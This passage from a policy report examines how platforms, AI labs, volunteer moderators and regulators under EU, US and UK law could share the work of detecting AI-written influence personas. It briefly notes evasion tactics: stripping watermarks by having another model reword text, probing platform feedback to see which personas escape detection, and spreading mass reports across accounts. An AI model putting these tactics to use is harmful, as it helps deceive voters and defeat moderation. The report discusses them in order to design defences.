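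Platforms could give priority to reports from people whose past reports were right, much as EU law does for approved organisations known as trusted flaggers. Operators could exploit this by building a good record first. Someone who reported fifty obvious spam bots and then one dissident would still have been right 98% of the time. Platforms should keep separate records for spam and for suspected personas, and require two-factor authentication for anyone with priority. They also shouldn't suspend moderators for honest mistakes, or moderators will stop reporting anything they aren't sure of.

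Reports of an account from several communities are better evidence than many reports from one. A thousand complaints from forty connected accounts should count as one source, while complaints from the moderators of three unrelated groups should count as three. This would make mass reporting less effective, but it would not help the port city if the personas stay in one Facebook Group and no other moderator sees them. A detailed report from one trusted moderator should therefore sometimes be enough on its own.

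Moderators also need to know whether they were right. A platform could replace its standard message with one saying that it had found linked accounts, found only a spammer, found nothing, or was still looking. Moderators would then learn which clues to trust. The Zurich experiment shows the problem with not telling them, since Reddit had shadowbanned 21 of the researchers' accounts and the moderators apparently never knew. But an operator who moderates a community would get the same answers and could use them to test which personas avoided detection. Platforms could reduce this risk by delaying the answers and leaving out how they found the links.

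Paid liaison staff can handle concerns that don't fit on a form. The moderators ADL interviewed asked for a dedicated contact for minority communities. Reddit responded by bringing Jewish community representatives into a programme that gives moderators closer support. It also created new procedures for passing on concerns from vulnerable communities and retrained its safety staff. These changes came only after an outside organisation took up the moderators' case, and a neighbourhood group with 5,000 members is unlikely to have that kind of support. Liaison staff would be most useful against influence operations if small communities could reach them too, at least before an election.

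Finally, a platform could alert other moderators when one community reports a suspicious account, but a single mistake could then get an innocent person banned from dozens of communities. *Altruism as Infrastructure* cites interviews with 26 Facebook Group moderators who cared more about having the final say than about an automated tool's accuracy. An alert should therefore prompt moderators to review the account instead of removing it for them, give the reason for suspicion, and expire if the platform finds nothing.

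## Who should be responsible, and what the law requires

If a platform alerts a moderator to a suspicious account and the moderator does nothing, it isn't obvious which of them has failed. The answer depends on what makes someone responsible. It could be that they can see the operation, can stop it, make money from the service, or suffer when somebody makes a mistake.

### Four grounds for responsibility

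If responsibility belongs to whoever can see an operation, everyone in the port city case shares it. The lab has the contractor's instructions, Meta can see that forty accounts use one phone, and the moderator knows where the ferry terminal is. But what a company sees depends partly on where it looks, so a lab could reduce its responsibility by keeping fewer records. The developer of an open-weight model would have almost no responsibility.

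The platform has the most power to stop an operation, which is a reason to hold it responsible. Meta can remove all forty accounts, while the lab can only withdraw its model and the moderator can only remove the accounts from one Group. But Meta may not know what the lab knows, so it can make only limited use of that power unless the lab shares its information.

Profit is a reason to make both companies pay, much as a factory pays to clean up its waste. Volunteers would owe nothing. Profit is a better guide to who should pay than to who should decide, because a company can save money by deciding carelessly. It is also of little help with Wikipedia, which a non-profit foundation runs.

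Meta's mistakes mostly harm other people. Meta estimates that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. For 200 billion items, even 0.05% would be 100 million wrongful removals. If Meta wrongly bans a member of the port city's Group, that person loses an account and the Group loses a member. If Meta misses the operation, the harm falls on voters. That gives residents a strong claim to a say in Meta's decisions and a right of appeal, but it's an odd reason to give them the work of detecting operations.

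These grounds can conflict even within one company. A law that fined Meta for every operation it missed, but not for wrongful bans, would make Meta remove too many accounts. A similar law for AI labs would give them a reason to ban customers who only looked suspicious.

The conflict is sharpest for volunteers. A moderator may be the only person who notices that the widow doesn't know the harbour, so on the first ground the moderator has a duty to catch her. But the moderator is unpaid and can't check her phone or remove the other 39 accounts. It is unfair to blame people for failing at a job when they lack the data or power to do it. Blaming them would probably also backfire, since volunteers who are already short of time might quit or refuse every newcomer.

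### Control without a duty to detect

One reply is that communities want control over their own spaces, and control brings responsibility. Facebook Group moderators have told researchers that they want the final say, Wikipedia's editors wrote their own rules for deleting AI text, and the moderators of r/changemyview were angry partly because nobody had asked them about the Zurich experiment. Platforms that took on all the responsibility would also want all the control.

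This is a good argument against letting platforms run every community, but a weaker one for making moderators responsible for detecting influence operations. A tenants' association, for example, can decide who may attend its meetings without being responsible for finding foreign agents among the tenants.

Moderators who insist on the final say become responsible for how they use it. If Meta tells them that forty members share a phone and they keep all forty, they are responsible for that choice. In practice Meta would remove the accounts anyway, because they break its rules everywhere. But the principle is useful in doubtful cases, where a moderator should have to answer for ignoring a clear warning but not for failing to spot a well-made persona.

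### What the EU requires of platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes duties on the companies that provide online services, not on the volunteers who moderate them. Several of its rules address problems that moderators complain about.

Anyone can send a company a notice about illegal content. The company must confirm that it received the notice, decide without undue delay, and tell the sender what it decided and how to challenge the decision. That would be much better than a standard message, but when a fake account posing as a widow posts an opinion about a naval agreement, the post is often legal. A moderator who reports the account only for breaking Meta's rules on fake accounts can't rely on the same right to an answer.

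National regulators give trusted flagger status to organisations with expertise in finding illegal content, and platforms must deal with notices from these organisations first. Individual moderators can't apply, but an association of moderators could. It would need to show that it was independent of the platforms and publish a report every year.

Under the DSA, platforms must also warn anyone who often sends clearly unfounded notices, then temporarily stop processing their notices. Platforms must consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of all the sender's notices, how serious the misuse was and, if possible, the sender's intent. Someone organising mass reporting can spread the notices across hundreds of accounts so that no single account sends many. The rule then helps only if the platform works out that the accounts are connected.

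The legal duty that best fits influence operations applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess, and take steps to reduce, the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, including risks from fake or automated accounts. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* mentions coordinated inauthentic behaviour as one of these risks. The duty applies even if the posts involved are legal. But a platform can meet it by improving its general systems and still ignore a particular moderator's tip.

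A voluntary code on disinformation supplements the DSA, and companies choose which of the code's commitments to accept. One commitment is to share information about influence operations that cross platforms. Twitter, now X, left the code in 2023. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under the code, records one network aimed at Europe that Meta removed in the second half of 2025. In the same period Meta acted against about 1.8 billion fake accounts on Facebook worldwide, so the networks it counts as influence operations are a tiny part of its work on fake accounts.

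Researchers who belong to a research organisation can ask the largest platforms for data that the public can't see, if a national regulator approves the project and it concerns risks of this kind. Researchers at non-profit groups can also access public data. A moderator who suspects that the widow's friends are active in other Groups would therefore have to find a university or charity willing to look.

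### Slow enforcement

The European Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), €120 million, on X in December 2025. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that the Commission considered X's blue checkmark misleading. *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), from the Polish regulator UKE, adds that platforms don't have to verify their users but mustn't pretend that they have. The Commission also objected to X's advertising archive and to the obstacles X created for researchers who wanted public data.

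All three failings make it harder for outsiders to recognise an operation. In *EU Commission’s enforcement action against X, and latest Democracy Shield plans*, Kinsella sees the fine as a sign that officials are taking deceptive accounts more seriously.

The Commission had opened the case in December 2023, so the decision took almost two years, while the contractor in the port city has three months. The decision also did little to show others what evidence is good enough, because the Commission didn't publish it. A committee of the US House of Representatives released it instead (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*).

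A case against TikTok concerns influence operations more directly. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the intelligence services described a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The Commission opened proceedings against the company that month. In October 2026 the company still faced only a possible fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* (2026).

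These cases take too long to help during the current election, though they can change how platforms prepare for the next one. According to eucrim, the Commission is preparing a protocol with national regulators for responding to major incidents of information manipulation, which would be faster. Forty personas in one Facebook Group would probably not count as a major incident.

### The AI Act's labels

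The EU's AI Act puts duties on labs and on the people who use their models. Its transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, most of them until December 2027. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the EU made only one exception for transparency, which gave generative systems that were on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Breaking the rules can now cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

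An AI system that talks to people has to tell them that it is an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which aren't binding, apply this rule to bots on social networks. They also say an AI agent should disclose whom it is acting for. If the contractor connects a model directly to the widow's account, the account should disclose that it is an AI. But if the contractor's staff choose the comments and post them by hand, this rule doesn't apply, because a person is passing on the text.

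Under another rule, anyone who uses AI professionally to write published text that informs the public about politics or other matters of public interest must label that text. Text is exempt if a person has properly reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission wants the responsible person's name and contact details to be easy to find, so a covert operator could hardly use the exemption. The rule still applies if the contractor works outside the EU, as long as the comments are meant for readers there.

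Private individuals don't have to label text they write with AI for purely personal reasons, and a post in a small closed group doesn't count as published. So a real resident can use ChatGPT to complain about the naval agreement without disclosing it, while the contractor probably can't. The moderator still can't tell them apart, because someone already lying about being a widow won't label the post as AI-written.

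The rule about marking could help moderators more. Providers of AI systems must mark their output so that software can recognise it, and they must give people who come across it a way to check for the mark. A moderator could paste the widow's comment into such a tool and get a more reliable answer than from a detector that judges style. But an operator can remove many marks by having another model reword the text, and a two-line comment has little room for a hidden mark. Platforms that only carry AI content have no duty under this rule either, though the Commission encourages them to preserve the marks.

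Around 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code on marking and labelling by the end of July, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The rules also cover open-source AI systems, but not a model on its own that someone else builds into a system. If the contractor built an open-weight model into a system, the contractor would probably be responsible for marking the text.

These rules don't require a lab to tell a platform about an operation it has caught. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The law defines these mainly as incidents involving deaths, serious damage, disruption of critical infrastructure or breaches of fundamental rights, so few influence operations would clearly qualify.

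### Fewer warnings from Washington

American law gives platforms more freedom. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. It also protects platforms that remove material in good faith. It covers users as well as companies, so it probably protects a moderator who leaves up a persona's post. Meta runs little legal risk if it ignores a warning about the widow persona. An AI lab's legal position is less certain because its own model wrote her comments.

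Congress would also have trouble ordering platforms to remove foreign political posts. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the post office from delivering foreign communist propaganda unless the recipient asked for it.

No general federal law requires labs to report influence operations. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it focuses on deaths, injuries and loss of control over models. The duty to disclose falls mainly on the operators. People who do political work in the US for a foreign government must generally register, but covert operators don't.

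Federal agencies used to supply some of the missing warnings. CNN (2026), the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) and Lawfare's *Democracy & Elections* describe what happened to four of these agencies.

| Federal body | What it did with warnings | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Told Facebook and Twitter what foreign spies were doing on their services | The attorney general dissolved it in February 2025 |
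| State Department's Global Engagement Center | Exposed foreign propaganda, including Russian meddling before the 2024 election | Congress let its funding lapse, and the department closed it in April 2025 |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Passed intelligence to state and local election offices | It lost about a third of its staff and paused its election work in 2025 |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Turned intelligence into public warnings, including about AI-made videos on X | The intelligence director scaled it back in August 2025 and moved its work to other offices |

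The Alliance for Securing Democracy called the last of these the only remaining federal body dedicated to tracking foreign interference of this kind.

The Trump administration accused these programmes of censoring Americans, and the intelligence director's office called its own centre redundant. During Trump's first term, CISA had pointed out false posts about voting to the platforms, at the urging of election officials from both parties. The concern about censorship has some basis, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat even a polite message as an order. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to such contacts because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it didn't settle when sharing information becomes pressure. Officials who spoke to CNN thought the administration could have shrunk the programmes instead of abruptly cancelling them.

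The federal government still has some capacity to respond to foreign election threats. The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* reports that two intelligence officials took over coordination for the 2026 midterms and promised to keep the existing procedure for notifying people about interference. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked how a warning would reach local election officials now that CISA had lost so many staff.

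By November it was harder for warnings to get through. CNN found that the channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016 (quoted in Political Wire, *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026). In 2024 CISA ran a war room and briefed reporters every few hours. The day before the 2026 vote, The New York Times reported that the agency would be largely absent this time (cited in Political Wire, *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). DiMolfetta also found weaker cooperation with companies (*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, 2026).

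It is unclear how much this has reduced detection. No company credited a government with the first signal in any of the 24 operations counted earlier, but ten of those have no stated source, and intelligence agencies may not want to be credited. The agencies mostly dealt with companies, election officials and the public, so a moderator would have heard about an operation only through one of them.

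### Britain's foreign interference offence

Britain has gone further than the EU or the US by making some influence operations a crime that platforms must act against. Under the National Security Act 2023, it can be an offence to mislead people on behalf of a foreign power in order to interfere in British politics. Lying about who you are can count as misleading people, even if the information you share is true. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of this offence on their services and take proportionate steps against it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

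A moderator's report about the widow would therefore have more legal weight in Britain, but only if something connected her to a foreign power, which is usually the last thing anyone finds out. The offence does not cover operations run by a domestic party or company.

The Online Safety Act can also place duties on volunteers. Members who moderate a Facebook Group aren't the provider of the service, but someone who runs an independent forum can be. In December 2024, the person who ran LFGSS, a London cycling forum, announced plans to close it because of the Act's demands and the personal liability. The Act covers many harms besides foreign interference, but a rule aimed only at influence operations could discourage people from running small forums in the same way.

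### Three ways to divide the work

The law leaves a lot of room for companies and communities to arrange the work themselves. The table shows who would act at each step under three possible arrangements.

| Step | Platform-led, with community tips | Lab-to-platform sharing by default | Independent clearing house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the first report | Moderator, or the platform's own systems | Lab | Moderator, lab, platform, journalist or researcher |
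| Looks for the rest of the operation | Platform | Lab, then platform | Clearing house compares reports, then platform and lab search their own data |
| Removes accounts | Platform | Lab bans the customer, platform removes the personas | Platform and lab |
| Tells the moderator | Platform | Platform | Clearing house |
| Pays | Platform | Lab and platform | Companies, governments or charities |

A platform-led system is closest to current practice and to the DSA. Meta and Reddit already work roughly this way, though they could handle tips much better. A platform-led system also gives the work to the company with the most power to stop an operation. Five investigators at $150,000 each would cost $750,000 a year, which Meta could easily afford but a new social network might not.

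This arrangement adds the least risk to privacy because the platform already has the data. The main dangers to speech are mass reporting and letting one company decide what is fake and then judge its own mistakes. There is no public record of a moderator's tip being the first to expose an AI-enabled political operation, so nobody can say how many more operations the platform would catch by handling tips better.

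The Brennan Center, an American legal think tank, also wants platforms and AI labs to detect more influence operations and publish regular reports on them. It wants the federal government to tell platforms what its agencies are seeing.

### Labs that share by default

Labs and platforms already exchange some leads, but they choose when to do so. Under a default rule, a lab that banned a customer for running an influence operation would have to alert the affected platforms within, say, three days, unless it had a good reason to wait. In the port city case, the lab would send Meta the two hundred comments. Meta would search for them, find the forty accounts, remove them and tell the Group's moderator.

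The extra work would be fairly small, since the lab has already investigated. Most of it would fall on the platform, which has to check each lead.

Privacy is a bigger problem, because the lab would be giving another company something that a customer typed in private. It could limit the harm by sending only the finished comments, account names and websites. In the EU it would also need a legal basis for sharing any personal data.

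Sharing leads would also spread labs' mistakes to platforms. If labs sent 200 leads a year and one in twenty was wrong, ten innocent customers would come under suspicion at a second company. Platforms should treat a lead as a reason to investigate, never as enough for a ban, and labs should tell customers about the sharing once telling them can no longer help an operator.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta support sharing in practice, but that doesn't mean they would support a rule requiring it. Such a rule would also miss operators who use open-weight models, and moderators' observations would play no part until a lab had found something.

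### An independent clearing house

Moderators would have an equal place in a clearing house, an independent body that collects reports from everyone. If a moderator sent it the widow's comments and a lab sent the same text, its staff could match the two reports and alert Meta. They could also record what Meta did next.

Schroeder and colleagues' proposed observatory comes closest to this, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* supports regional versions. A clearing house with 30 staff, at the same $150,000 each, would cost $4.5 million a year, not counting computers and lawyers. The EU already charges the largest platforms for supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual profit. For a company with $60 billion in profit, the limit is $30 million, so a much smaller levy would cover the clearing house.

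Child protection offers a precedent. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent it more than 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025. But that material is illegal and software can recognise copies of known images, whereas someone has to judge whether forty accounts that oppose a naval agreement are run by one contractor.

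Americans have also tried something closer to a clearing house for elections. In 2020 the Election Integrity Partnership, led by researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington, took reports from election officials and civil-society groups and passed some of them to platforms. Republicans in Congress accused it of helping the government censor Americans, and the researchers faced subpoenas and lawsuits. In 2024 Stanford cut back its Internet Observatory, which had helped run the partnership.

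A new body could avoid some of that trouble by accepting only evidence about fake identities and coordination, and never asking a platform to remove an opinion. It should let people challenge reports about them, delete unconfirmed reports quickly and take no instructions from a government. It would still hold a list of political accounts under suspicion, which hackers and governments would want. It would also add a step between the moderator and Meta, so a moderator with strong evidence shortly before a vote should send it directly to Meta as well as to the new body.
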